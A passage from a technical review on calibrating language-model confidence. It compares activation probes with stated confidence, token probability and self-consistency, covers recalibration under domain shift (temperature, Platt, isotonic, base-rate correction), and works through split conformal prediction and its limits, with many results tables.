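| Stated confidence, isotonic | 0.013 | 0.267 | 0.245 | 0.310 |
| Stated confidence, Platt | 0.047 | 0.285 | 0.250 | 0.348 |
| Token probability, raw | 0.251 | 0.689 | 0.500 | 0.897 |
| Surface features | 0.042 | 0.340 | 0.251 | 0.405 |

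(The probe's figures come from a second run, so they differ slightly from its earlier ECEs of 0.014 on EntityQuestions and 0.075 on SimpleQA.)

After isotonic regression, the stated confidence's ECE on TriviaQA is no worse than the probe's, but it still ranks answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.825 against 0.948 for the probe. On the other datasets, the recalibrated confidences are far too high. About 29% of the EntityQuestions answers with a readable stated confidence were right, so an ECE of 0.267 means that the mean recalibrated confidence was at most 0.56. The probe's scores followed the fall in accuracy much more closely.

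The failure on EntityQuestions probably comes mostly from the change in base rate. The stated confidence ranks answers there almost as well as on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.812 against 0.825), so subtracting a constant from the recalibrated logits might remove most of the error. This correction would help less on SimpleQA, where the AUROC is only 0.627. The probe also does poorly on SimpleQA, with a Brier score of 0.076 in the first run, worse than the 0.062 that a constant score equal to the model's accuracy would get.

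Qwen3-14B gave a readable confidence for only 72% of its NQ-open answers, while the probe scored all of them. The probe was still better calibrated on the questions where enough answers had a readable confidence, with an ECE of 0.067 compared with 0.423 for the raw stated confidence, so the missing values don't explain its lead.

The results reverse on MATH-500, a set of maths problems of which Qwen3-14B solves about 94%. Xi and colleagues applied the TriviaQA probe without any maths training or recalibration and compared it with stated confidence on the 70% of answers that had a readable confidence number. The last row below gives the figures for a constant score.

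| MATH-500 | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.045 | 0.638 | 0.052 |
| TriviaQA probe | 0.398 | 0.864 | 0.236 |
| Constant score of 0.944 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.053 |

The probe ranks the answers much better, but its scores are far too low. If they are too low throughout, their mean is about 0.55, compared with about 0.73 on TriviaQA. Label shift can't be the cause, because a higher share of right answers would have raised the mean. Something about maths text or long calculations must lower the logits. The stated confidence has a low ECE mainly because the model usually states a high number and is usually right, and its Brier score is hardly better than that of a constant prediction.

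### Judges on hard and easy benchmarks

A language model can also judge which of two responses is better. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes with a Brier loss to predict whether the judge's verdict is right. They used eight judges and PPE, a collection of response pairs with one part based on objectively correct answers and another on human preferences. The new benchmarks were JudgeBench, with 620 hard pairs on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and RewardBench, with about 3,000 mostly easier pairs. They also measured self-consistency, the fraction of ten sampled verdicts that agree with a response, which takes about ten times as much computation.

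| Mean ECE over eight judges | Probe | Stated confidence | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 0.055 | 0.140 | 0.182 |
| PPE, preference | 0.078 | 0.162 | 0.196 |
| JudgeBench | 0.089 | 0.154 | 0.213 |
| RewardBench | 0.132 | 0.041 | 0.094 |

On JudgeBench, the probe has a lower ECE than stated confidence for all eight judges, although the two are nearly equal for GPT-OSS-20B. On RewardBench, stated confidence has the lower ECE for all eight.

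Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the judges' higher accuracy on RewardBench, which makes an overconfident measure look better calibrated and a cautious one look worse. For example, suppose a judge states 0.90 confidence in every verdict and a probe always returns 0.65. If 65% of the verdicts are right, the stated confidence has an ECE of 0.25 and the probe has an ECE of zero. If 90% are right, the two values swap, even though neither measure has changed and neither separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

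Real judges come close to this example. One fine-tuned judge, J1 LLaMA 8B, has a stated-confidence ECE of 0.263 on JudgeBench and 0.007 on RewardBench. If its scores were spread over ten bins, sampling noise alone would produce an ECE of about 0.018 on 3,000 pairs, so 0.007 suggests that nearly all its stated numbers fall into one or two bins. The probes rank verdicts only slightly better. Over the seven judges with reported AUROCs on JudgeBench, their mean AUROC is 0.62, compared with 0.60 for stated confidence. For LLaMA 8B, the probe's AUROC is 0.52, close to chance.

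The paper describes the probes as conservative by design and recommends this for uses in which a false alarm does less harm than a missed error. In its threshold analysis, the probes' most confident verdicts are more accurate than those with the highest stated confidence, though there are fewer of them. But the Brier loss doesn't favor scores that are too low. A linear regression, like a logistic probe, matches its mean score to the base rate of its training data, and that base rate probably still largely determined the probe's mean score on RewardBench. A probe trained on easy questions can instead give scores that are too high. On SimpleQA, where under 7% of answers were right, Xi and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.089. Scores that were too low can account for less than 0.07 of that, so some scores must have been too high.

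The paper's main measure of calibration also favours low scores. It weights each difference between outcome and score by the score, then takes the range of the running total (a weighted Kuiper statistic). An error of the same size therefore counts half as much at a score of 0.4 as at 0.8. For GPT-OSS-20B on JudgeBench, the probe is best by this measure, but majority voting over ten samples has a lower ECE (0.100 against the probe's 0.126).

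### Giving every measure the same labels

None of the judge baselines used the PPE labels for recalibration. The probe also had some of the baseline's information, because the prompt asked the judge to state its uncertainty in words before the verdict and the probe read the last token. Recalibrating the stated confidence on PPE would presumably have brought it closer to the probe on JudgeBench and reduced its advantage on RewardBench, because the recalibration map would have carried over PPE's lower accuracy.

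The forecasting team did include recalibrated baselines in a separate experiment on competition maths. They trained probes on easier maths problems and tested them on 580 answers to 145 AIME and AMC problems. They used two models, the original Qwen3-8B and a version trained with DCPO, a method that rewards both correct answers and calibrated stated confidence.

| Model | Measure | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
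| Original Qwen3-8B | Probe | 0.894 | 0.083 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | Best output measure | 0.752 | 0.270 |
| DCPO-trained Qwen3-8B | Probe | 0.929 | 0.143 |
| DCPO-trained Qwen3-8B | Best output measure | 0.865 | 0.125 |

Among the output measures, token probability has the highest AUROC for both models. The lowest ECE comes from token probability for the original model and stated confidence for the DCPO-trained model, both after isotonic regression. The original model didn't state a confidence in this test, so its probe was compared with fewer output measures.

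For the DCPO-trained model, the recalibrated stated confidence has a lower ECE than the probe, but the size of the difference is unclear. The two ECEs differ by 0.018, while the paper reports a difference of 0.040 with an interval from 0.009 to 0.074. With 15 bins and four answers per problem, chance alone would produce an ECE between about 0.05 and 0.10 if the scores were evenly spread, so a difference of 0.018 would be weak evidence of better calibration. The probe's lead in ranking is better supported, with an interval from 0.023 to 0.109 for the DCPO-trained model and from 0.090 to 0.197 for the original model.

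The fairest comparison for a probe is with a model output trained on the same examples. Xi and colleagues use ConfTuner, which fine-tunes the model's stated confidence with a Brier loss, on the same 10,000 TriviaQA questions that they used to train their probe. The next table shows the results averaged over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA.

| Qwen3-14B, three new datasets | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
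|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, raw | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Stated confidence after ConfTuner | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Probe | 0.062 | 0.795 | 0.126 |

Fine-tuning removes 87% of the difference in ECE between the raw stated confidence and the probe, and it gives the stated confidence a slightly better AUROC. The probe still has half the ECE. These results come from one ConfTuner run on one model, and fine-tuning changes the answers a little, so small differences are weak evidence. On SimpleQA, the fine-tuned confidence ranks answers clearly better than the probe (0.769 against 0.670). Kapoor and colleagues likewise found that training adapters worked better than probing frozen activations on open-ended questions.

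Xi and colleagues also trained the base version of Qwen3-14B to state the probe's scores. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.113 on the three new datasets, or 0.099 when trained on the average probe score for each question. On MATH-500, this model's stated confidence combined the probe's ranking (AUROC 0.872) with a usable scale (ECE 0.053). Training can therefore make a model state the underlying information, even though the original model's stated numbers don't reflect it well.

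More labels can't help much if an output measure ranks answers poorly. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,957 items from eight datasets, covering topics such as unsafe actions by AI agents and deceptive behaviour. They took four signals, including stated confidence and agreement among five samples, from the outputs of two commercial models, Sonnet and Gemini. They used each signal raw and after Platt scaling or isotonic regression on training items. They then used the scores to decide whether to accept the model's answer or that of a committee of three people.

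A perfect choice between Sonnet and the committee would be right on 78.0% of the items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Over 260 configurations, the actual choices were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better single source, even with the decision rule that did best on the test items. Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, and recalibration can't fix this. The human confidence ratings may also partly explain the lower accuracy. Because Sonnet and Gemini are closed models, Shi and colleagues trained their probes on the open model Qwen 3.5 9B.

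Training a probe on labels does not always make it rank answers better than P(True) does. In the medical experiments of Mishra and colleagues, P(True) matched the probe's AUROC on the two larger models.

### Whether the measures move together

The forecasting study tested whether the probe's score and the stated probability change together when the evidence in the prompt changes. If they always did, one of them would be redundant apart from its scale. The study removed one news article from the prompt in 1,303 cases and inserted a misleading one in 489. Across all these cases, the two measures moved in the same direction 84% of the time, and the sizes of their changes had a rank correlation of 0.57.

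In 107 cases, removing an article changed the stated probability by more than 0.05 but changed the written reasoning no more than repeated sampling would. The probe still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these cases. These tests compare separate runs on edited prompts, so they don't show whether the measures move together over successive turns of one conversation. They also show only that both measures respond to the same evidence, not that either changes by the right amount.

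Agreement among samples can change even when the questions and the model's accuracy stay the same. When the sampling temperature (the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words) rose from 0.2 to 2.0, the share of forecasts that matched the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%. Mean stated confidence stayed near 50%, and accuracy stayed near 37% until the temperature passed 1.6. A confidence score based on agreement would therefore have lost its calibration.

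The probe and the stated confidence differ more clearly on multiple-choice questions. Xi and colleagues trained a new probe for Qwen3-14B on MMLU questions and tested it on 1,502 others, each with its options in four orders. They grouped the questions by whether the model's most common answer changed with the order.

| Most common answer | Accuracy | Mean probe score | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
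| Always the same, right | 98.7% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Changes with the order | 42.0% | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Always the same, wrong | 4.4% | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The probe's mean score falls sharply when the model's answer depends on the order of the options, but the stated confidence barely changes. Most of the probe's usefulness comes from these questions, because the model is partly guessing on them. Over all the questions, the probe's ECE is 0.030, compared with 0.085 for the raw stated confidence. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options, the ECE is 0.089 for the probe and 0.127 for the raw stated confidence.

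Both measures fail when the model gives the same wrong answer in every order. The probe's mean score is then 0.67, higher than for questions where the answer keeps changing, although almost none of these answers are right. Averaging the probe's score with the stated confidence wouldn't catch such errors, because both are high.

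## Recalibrating a probe for a new domain

A probe may still rank answers well in a new domain but give scores that are too high or too low. Refitting the map from scores to probabilities may then be enough to recalibrate the probe, and this takes far fewer labels than training a new one. The result depends on the choice of map and on whether the labels come from the old domain or the new one.

### What each map can change

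Temperature scaling can make scores more or less extreme, but it has no intercept to correct for a wrong base rate. The earlier invented probe, which scores every statement 0.8 or 0.2 and is calibrated at a base rate of 50%, has an ECE of 0.26 at a base rate of 10%. Fitting T on unlimited labelled data from the new domain gives exactly 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, because the probe's verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 are still right 80% of the time, matching its 80% confidence in them. Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −2.20 changes the scores to 0.31 and 0.03 and reduces the ECE to zero.

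*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) gives real examples of recalibration, although for verbalized confidence rather than probes. It fits each calibration map on half of a dataset's labelled answers and measures expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half.

| Model and dataset | Raw ECE | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
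| Qwen2.5-3B, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 |

We would expect an ECE of 0.30 if T became so large that every score moved close to 0.5, while only about 20% of the answers were right. Alexandari and colleagues likewise found that variants of temperature scaling with a separate bias for each class worked better than temperature scaling alone as preparation for base-rate correction.

Temperature scaling also leaves every decision at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tests this on language models that judge whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures lowered the ECE and Brier score of Gemma-31B, but all its decisions stayed the same, including the wrong ones made with high confidence.

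Platt scaling can change both the scale and the threshold of a probe's scores, but no increasing map can improve their ranking. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on a dataset in which the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. On ordinary true and false statements, its AUROC was about 0.28. A negative slope would reverse the ranking and raise the AUROC to about 0.72, but you would need labels from the new domain to know that the slope should be negative.

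If the AUROC falls to 0.5, a calibrator can do no better than give every item the base rate. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that several detectors that read model internals ranked items no better than chance on new datasets.

### The part of the Brier score that recalibration can reduce

The Brier score shows the difference between these cases if we split it into three parts:

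Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the calibration error from the earlier two-part split. *Uncertainty* is π(1 − π), where π is the base rate. It equals the Brier score of always predicting π. *Resolution* is the weighted mean squared difference between π and the observed frequency at each score, so it is high when the probe separates likely from unlikely items. Uncertainty minus resolution is the earlier refinement term. The table applies the three-part split to the invented probe.

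| Base rate and map | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, raw | 0 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| 10%, raw or best temperature | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| 10%, Platt scaling | 0 | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.075 |
| 10%, constant score of 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The probe is perfectly calibrated at the original base rate and badly calibrated at 10%, yet its raw Brier score is 0.160 at both. The score's uncertainty term is lower at 10%, which offsets the new calibration error. Platt scaling removes that error, but the probe's resolution is only 0.015, so its Brier score is only that much better than the score from always predicting the base rate.

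Recalibration can improve only the reliability term, and a poor map also loses resolution. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, prove that the excess squared error of a recalibrated classifier, compared with the best possible map, is the calibration error that remains plus the resolution that the map destroyed. (They call resolution "sharpness", which has a different meaning here.)

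### Calibrators fitted on old data

A map fitted on old data can correct only the errors already present in that data. If new text adds 1 to every logit, the map does not adjust for the change. The standard evidence comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), in which Ovadia, Nado and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on data from the original distribution and tested it on shifted data. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, at five intensities each. In Criteo, a dataset of 37 million records for predicting clicks on online adverts, they replaced some category values with random ones.

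| ECE on shifted data | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Criteo, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

These ECEs use the confidence in the predicted class. On images, temperature scaling still helped under shift, but ECE with it rose steeply as the distortions became stronger. On Criteo, it made calibration worse than leaving the scores unchanged, possibly because the network was slightly underconfident on the original data and the fitted temperature therefore made its scores more extreme. More extreme scores would worsen calibration once random categories had weakened the evidence.

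Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points, performed best on images, but the method doesn't transfer directly to probes. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single best solution, so retraining it from another starting point gives the same probe. Training on different samples of the data would give different probes, but they would all use the same activations as input. Ovadia and colleagues found that methods that model uncertainty only in a network's last layer did worse than the ordinary network on shifted images. This is also discouraging for linear probes, which resemble such a layer.

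*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* is the closest test of a calibrator fitted on old data for activation probes, if its calibration maps were in fact fitted on textbook questions. In this medical study, Platt scaling removed about 60% of the error in the other styles.

### A video probe on an outside benchmark

In October 2026, Ben-Ami and colleagues published a more detailed test of repairing a probe with labels from the new domain. Their probe detects whether a video model has been shown the evidence it needs, not whether an answer is correct. But it is an L2-penalized logistic regression on the activations of a frozen model, usually Qwen3-VL-8B, so its scores can go wrong in the same ways as a correctness probe's.

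The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.104, 0.144 and 0.139 on three in-domain evaluations, which Ben-Ami and colleagues consider too high for a signal used to decide when to answer. They then trained a probe on 3,059 video windows, 68.8% of which contained the evidence, and applied it unchanged to OVO-Bench, an outside benchmark with its own definition of the task. Only 13.1% of the 3,913 windows in OVO-Bench contained the evidence.

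| Measure on OVO-Bench | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC of the transferred probe | 0.748 |
| AUROC of a probe trained on OVO-Bench | 0.832 |
| ECE of the transferred probe | 0.8079 |
| Accuracy at the old threshold | 0.1377 |
| Accuracy at the best threshold for the new data | 0.8681 |
| Accuracy of always answering "not ready" | 0.8694 |

The transferred probe scored 99.3% of the windows above 0.5. Its mean score of 0.9385 exceeded the base rate of 0.1306 by 0.8079, exactly the ECE. The scores must therefore have been too high in every bin, an error that an intercept can reduce.

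Label shift alone can't explain this error, although Ben-Ami and colleagues attribute the benefit of repair entirely to base rates. Label shift should have lowered the mean score, because fewer windows contained the evidence. If the probe had no class weights, its mean score in the original domain was about 0.69, so the mean rose, and something else about the new videos or questions must have raised the logits. Even if both base rates were known, the usual correction would subtract only 2.69 from each logit, reducing a score of 0.94 to about 0.51.

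This also explains why repair without labels fails here. Black-box shift estimation infers the new base rate from the share of scores above the old threshold. That share is 99.3%, so its estimate would be that nearly every window contains the evidence. For example, if 90% of windows with the evidence and 50% of the others scored above 0.5 in the original domain, the estimated base rate would be 123%. Ben-Ami and colleagues reject the method because it relies on the threshold that no longer works. They reject temperature scaling because it can't change any decision at 0.5. Expectation-maximization would probably fail too, since a rise in the mean score raises its estimate of the base rate.

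They then labelled eight videos from each new dataset and refitted only the threshold, repeating this with 200 random choices of videos. One method was Platt scaling with a fixed slope and a free intercept. The other chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

| Accuracy | Base rate | Old threshold | Youden's J | Platt intercept | Best possible threshold | Constant verdict |
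|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVO-Bench | 13.1% | 0.138 | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.868 | 0.869 |
| Fine-grained Action | 27.3% | 0.576 | 0.646 | 0.728 | 0.731 | 0.727 |
| NExT-GQA | 19.7% | 0.674 | 0.652 | 0.801 | 0.806 | 0.803 |
| ActivityNet | 18.5% | 0.472 | 0.598 | 0.810 | 0.815 | 0.815 |

The Platt intercept recovers almost all the accuracy available from any threshold. Youden's J does much worse with the same labels, and on NExT-GQA it does worse than the old threshold. Youden's J weights the error rates on ready and not-ready windows equally, even when there are six times as many not-ready windows, so it accepts too many windows when ready ones are rare.

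Accuracy is a poor measure of the repair, because always answering "not ready" does about as well. The repaired probe is better than a constant prediction only in its ranking. If its logits are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, an AUROC of 0.748 at this base rate gives a resolution of about 0.012. The best possible Brier score would then be 0.10, against 0.11 for the constant prediction. Without repair, the Brier score is above 0.65. Ben-Ami and colleagues don't report ECE after repair, so we don't know how much calibration error remained after the intercept adjustment.

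Across 12 datasets, the repair helped only where the base rate was far from 50%. On the seven datasets with base rates between 13% and 29%, eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of the gap between the old threshold and the best one. On the five balanced datasets, that gap was only 0.008. Eight labelled videos slightly lowered accuracy there, because a new estimate adds more error than it removes when the old threshold is already nearly right.

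### How many target labels a repair needs

On OVO-Bench, eight videos contain about 745 labeled windows on average, but windows from the same video are alike. If labels from the same video had a correlation of 0.1, the 745 labels would carry about as much information as 73 independent ones.

Fitting an intercept takes few labels because only their average matters. Maximum likelihood sets the intercept so that the mean corrected score on the labelled items equals the fraction of them that are positive. A builder can estimate the new base rate from a random labelled sample, then adjust the intercept until the mean score over all unlabelled items matches that estimate. Unlike the usual base-rate correction, this also removes any constant error in the logits that has another cause.

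The standard error of a base rate π estimated from n independent labels is √(π(1 − π)/n). The last column shows how this error affects the hypothetical probe's score of 0.80, which should become 0.31 at a base rate of 10%.

| Labels | Standard error at 50% | Standard error at 10% | Corrected score if the estimate is off by one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.14 or 0.43 |
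| 100 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.23 or 0.37 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.27 or 0.34 |

At a base rate of 10%, a sample of 25 labels has a 7% chance of containing no positives, in which case maximum likelihood would push every score to zero. About 100 labels are enough for a rough correction, and 400 for a fairly precise one.

Fitting the slope as well takes more labels. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.75 and normally distributed logits, the base rate is 10%, and the true slope is 1, the standard error of the fitted slope is about 0.4 with 100 labels and 0.2 with 400. With only 100 labels, it may therefore be safer to keep the slope from the old data.

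Sun and colleagues first fit a flexible map on plentiful old labels, then apply the base-rate correction using a few labels from the new domain. According to their bounds, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about ten times as many new labels with this method, but 32 times as many when fitting the flexible map on new data alone.

A simulation tested the method on a classifier that was underconfident in its original domain. It used 1,000 labels from that domain, with a base rate of 50%, and 100 from the new domain, with a base rate of 10%. The flexible map sorts the scores into bins with equal numbers of items and replaces each score with the observed frequency of positive labels in its bin.

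| Recalibration | Remaining calibration error | Lost resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map from old labels | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.029 |
| Map from new labels | 0.002 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
| Base-rate correction alone | 0.026 | 0 | 0.035 |
| Map from old labels, then correction | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.013 |

The map from the new labels has the worst Brier score despite its low calibration error. With only 100 labels, it used four or five bins, so the top bin mixed the ten or so positives with at least as many negatives. A tester who looked only at ECE would have preferred it to the map from old labels, which has half the Brier score. (Platt scaling on the new labels would keep the ranking, so it would lose no resolution.)

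Label shift holds by construction in this simulation. On OVO-Bench, the second step would have left the scores far too high, and the builder would have had to match the mean score to the new base rate instead.

### Training on several domains

A calibrator can't restore ranking accuracy that a probe has lost in a new domain, but training the probe on broader data sometimes can. Ying and colleagues' probe trained on all their domains did well on each of them, but this result doesn't show how it would do on a domain missing from its training data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes transfer poorly between tasks, and it cites earlier work in which probes trained on two tasks did not generalize to a third.

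Ben-Ami and colleagues had more success with unfamiliar domains. They trained one probe on several families of video benchmarks, weighted equally, and tested it on a family they had left out. AUROC on the five held-out families ranged from 0.653 to 0.761, compared with 0.745 to 0.874 for probes trained on those families. On average, the transferred probe kept 92% of the AUROC but only 78% of the margin over chance. Allowing two families that share 221 videos to fall on opposite sides of the split raised the average from 92% to 95%, so even a small overlap in sources makes transfer look better. Ben-Ami and colleagues don't report ECE for this experiment.

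In the earlier experiments, mixing medical writing styles or combining trivia with arithmetic only slightly worsened the probe's results on its original domain, but pooling can still hurt calibration within each domain. Suppose a builder pools equal numbers of answers from two domains, with 70% correct in the first and 10% in the second, and the probe can't tell the domains apart. It learns the overall base rate of 40%. If the domains differ only in base rate, a score of 0.50 should be 0.78 in the first and 0.14 in the second, even though the pooled ECE can be zero.

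Activations usually encode the topic, so a linear probe can learn a different offset for each training domain. This preserves calibration on those domains, but the offset the probe gives to an unfamiliar domain is largely arbitrary. Training on more domains can therefore improve how the probe ranks examples from an unfamiliar domain and still leave the intercept wrong.

Anyone with labelled data from several domains can estimate how far the intercept will need to move in a new one by leaving out each domain in turn, fitting the probe on the rest, and measuring the shift needed on the domain left out. With 25 labels and a base rate of 10%, the standard error of the estimated intercept is about 0.7 logits. If the intercept typically moves by less than that, refitting it on 25 labels is likely to make calibration worse. If it typically moves by 2 logits or more, refitting it on even 25 labels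 is much better than leaving it unchanged.

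## Conformal guarantees on probe scores and when they fail

Unlike recalibration, conformal prediction leaves a probe's scores unchanged and uses each one to choose a set of labels, which can contain "true", "false", both or neither. A threshold fitted on labelled held-out items makes the sets contain the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90%, even if the probe is badly calibrated. The only assumption is that the held-out items and the new one are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Random samples from a single source meet this condition, but a distribution shift usually breaks it.

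### Split conformal prediction for a true/false probe

In split conformal prediction, the items that set the threshold are separate from those that trained the probe. Let p be the probe's score for a statement, so that it gives "true" a probability of p and "false" a probability of 1 − p. With 99 labelled calibration statements and a permitted error rate α of 10%, the procedure is as follows:

1. For each calibration statement, compute a *nonconformity score*, which is 1 minus the probability the probe gives to the correct label. A true statement with p = 0.85 gets 0.15, and a false one with p = 0.85 gets 0.85.
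2. Sort the n nonconformity scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here k is 100 × 0.9, so q is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new statement, compute the nonconformity score that each label would have if it were correct, and keep every label whose score is at most q.

If q is 0.70, the set contains "true" when p is at least 0.30 and "false" when p is at most 0.70. A statement with p = 0.85 therefore gets only "true", and one with p = 0.50 gets both labels. With a more accurate probe, q might be 0.35. A statement with p = 0.50 would then get an empty set, because neither label has a probability of at least 0.65.

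The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

We can prove this by ranking the new statement's nonconformity score for its correct label together with the 99 calibration scores. Because the scores are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it can't exceed the 90th smallest calibration score, and the set contains the correct label. This happens with probability 90/100, which ties can only increase. For n calibration items, the probability is k/(n + 1), and k is chosen so that this is at least 1 − α.

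With fewer than nine calibration items and α = 10%, k is larger than n, so only the set containing both labels has a guarantee.

The 90% probability is an average over calibration sets as well as over new statements. Coverage (the share of new statements whose prediction sets contain the correct label) varies around 90% from one calibration set of 99 statements to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A builder who fits the threshold once could therefore get 86% coverage, even without distribution shift.

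### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal coverage is no evidence that a probe's scores are calibrated. Doubling a probe's weights and bias can ruin its calibration, but every prediction set stays the same. The doubling stretches the nonconformity scores without changing their order, and the threshold moves with them. Temperature scaling has no effect on the sets for the same reason. (A Platt intercept does change them, because it moves true and false statements in opposite directions relative to their correct labels.)

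The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the statements that get a single label, which a user is most likely to act on. If q is 0.5 or more, every set contains one label or both. A set with both labels always includes the correct one, so all the errors are in single-label sets. If 40% of statements get a single label and 10% of all sets miss the correct one, a quarter of the single labels are wrong. If q is below 0.5, every set contains one label or none, and an empty set counts as an error, so single labels are right at least 90% of the time. But q falls below 0.5 only when the probe classifies about 90% of the calibration statements correctly.

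Coverage can also differ between topics. Suppose 80% of the calibration statements are about geography and 20% are about medicine. Coverage of 95% on geography and 70% on medicine averages to 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds even though 30% of the medical prediction sets omit the correct label.

### Predicting a model's answer before it reasons

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, use conformal prediction to decide when a language model can skip its written reasoning. Their linear probes take Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt, after layer 18 of 32, and predict which answer the model will give after reasoning. If the probe's highest class probability reaches a threshold, the system returns the predicted answer. Otherwise the model writes out its reasoning. The labels are the model's later answers, so a probe can correctly predict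 an answer that is factually wrong.

They cite the split conformal guarantee, but they set the threshold by another rule. They take the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the accepted validation items have a correct prediction. (The symbol α stands for the permitted error in their statement of the guarantee and for the required accuracy of 0.9 in this rule.)

The guarantee does not apply to the rule. The theorem limits the share of all items whose sets miss the right label, but the rule targets accuracy among accepted items, which can be far below 90% even when coverage is 90%. Searching for a threshold also favours lucky results. If a probe is right 88% of the time at some threshold, it has a 33% chance of showing at least 90% accuracy on 100 accepted validation items, and the search tries many thresholds. A probe that guesses at random between two answers has at least a 50% chance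 of passing, because the search can choose a threshold that accepts only the most confident validation item, and that guess is right half the time.

Ashok and May had up to 50,000 examples per dataset for training and validation, so chance probably matters little where many items pass the threshold, though it may matter more for rarer behaviours. When the probes predicted whether the model would follow a required JSON format, accuracy among accepted items was as low as 84% on one dataset, without any deliberate distribution shift.

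On 27 text classification datasets, the method cut the computation used for generation by 65% on average. Accuracy rose by 0.46 percentage points on average and never fell by more than 1.34. To test transfer, one multiple-choice or sentiment dataset was left out at a time, and the probe was trained and calibrated on the others. On average, the method then saved 81% of the computation, and accuracy fell by 2.3%.

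We can't tell from a 2.3% loss in accuracy whether 90% of the accepted predictions matched the model's answers. These tasks have two possible answers, so when the probe and the model disagree, exactly one of them is correct, and disagreements that help accuracy offset those that hurt it. The probes could have mispredicted 10% of the model's answers and still produced a loss of 2.3%.

The larger saving is also a reason for caution, because it suggests that the probes accepted a larger share of items on unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones. When the multiple-choice probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, they accepted an average of 37% of items. Even if the sentiment probes had accepted everything, the average over both tasks would have been only about 72%, which is below the saving on unfamiliar datasets. This comparison assumes that the saving roughly equals the share of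 accepted items. One possible cause is that easy datasets in the pooled validation data allowed a low threshold, which then also applied to harder questions.

The method did not work for correctness. Probes used to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly had an accuracy close to chance.

### A guarantee for systems that can abstain

For a system that either answers or abstains, *Conformal risk control* guarantees a limit on the share of all items that the system answers wrongly. Raising the threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, so it never increases this share, and an argument much like the rank proof applies.

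*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applies a conformal guarantee to reasoning problems, using sampled answers rather than activation probes. The method samples 16 chains of thought per problem, combines their answers in a weighted vote, and answers only if the winner's share of the vote exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the lowest at which the share of calibration prompts answered incorrectly is at most α − (1 − α)/n, where n is the number of calibration prompts. With 200 calibration prompts and α = 10%, this allows 19 wrong answers rather than 20.

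They compared thresholds with and without the correction over five combinations of model and dataset and two target error rates. The mean error exceeded the target in five of ten cases without the correction and in one with it, but the two mean errors never differed by more than 0.007. With a few hundred calibration items, omitting the correction does little harm, so the choice of what to control matters more for a rule like the one Ashok and May use.

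Limiting wrong answers as a share of all prompts can still allow many errors among the prompts the system answers. On the hardest competition maths problems, Qwen3-8B answered 9.4% of the prompts wrongly, within the target of 10%. But it answered only 55% of the prompts, so about 17% of its answers were wrong. A system that always abstains also meets any target. Gu and colleagues prove that abstaining improves accuracy among the answered prompts only if right answers exceed the threshold more often than wrong ones. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the two rates were close, and abstaining improved accuracy only slightly.

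### A probe with a third class

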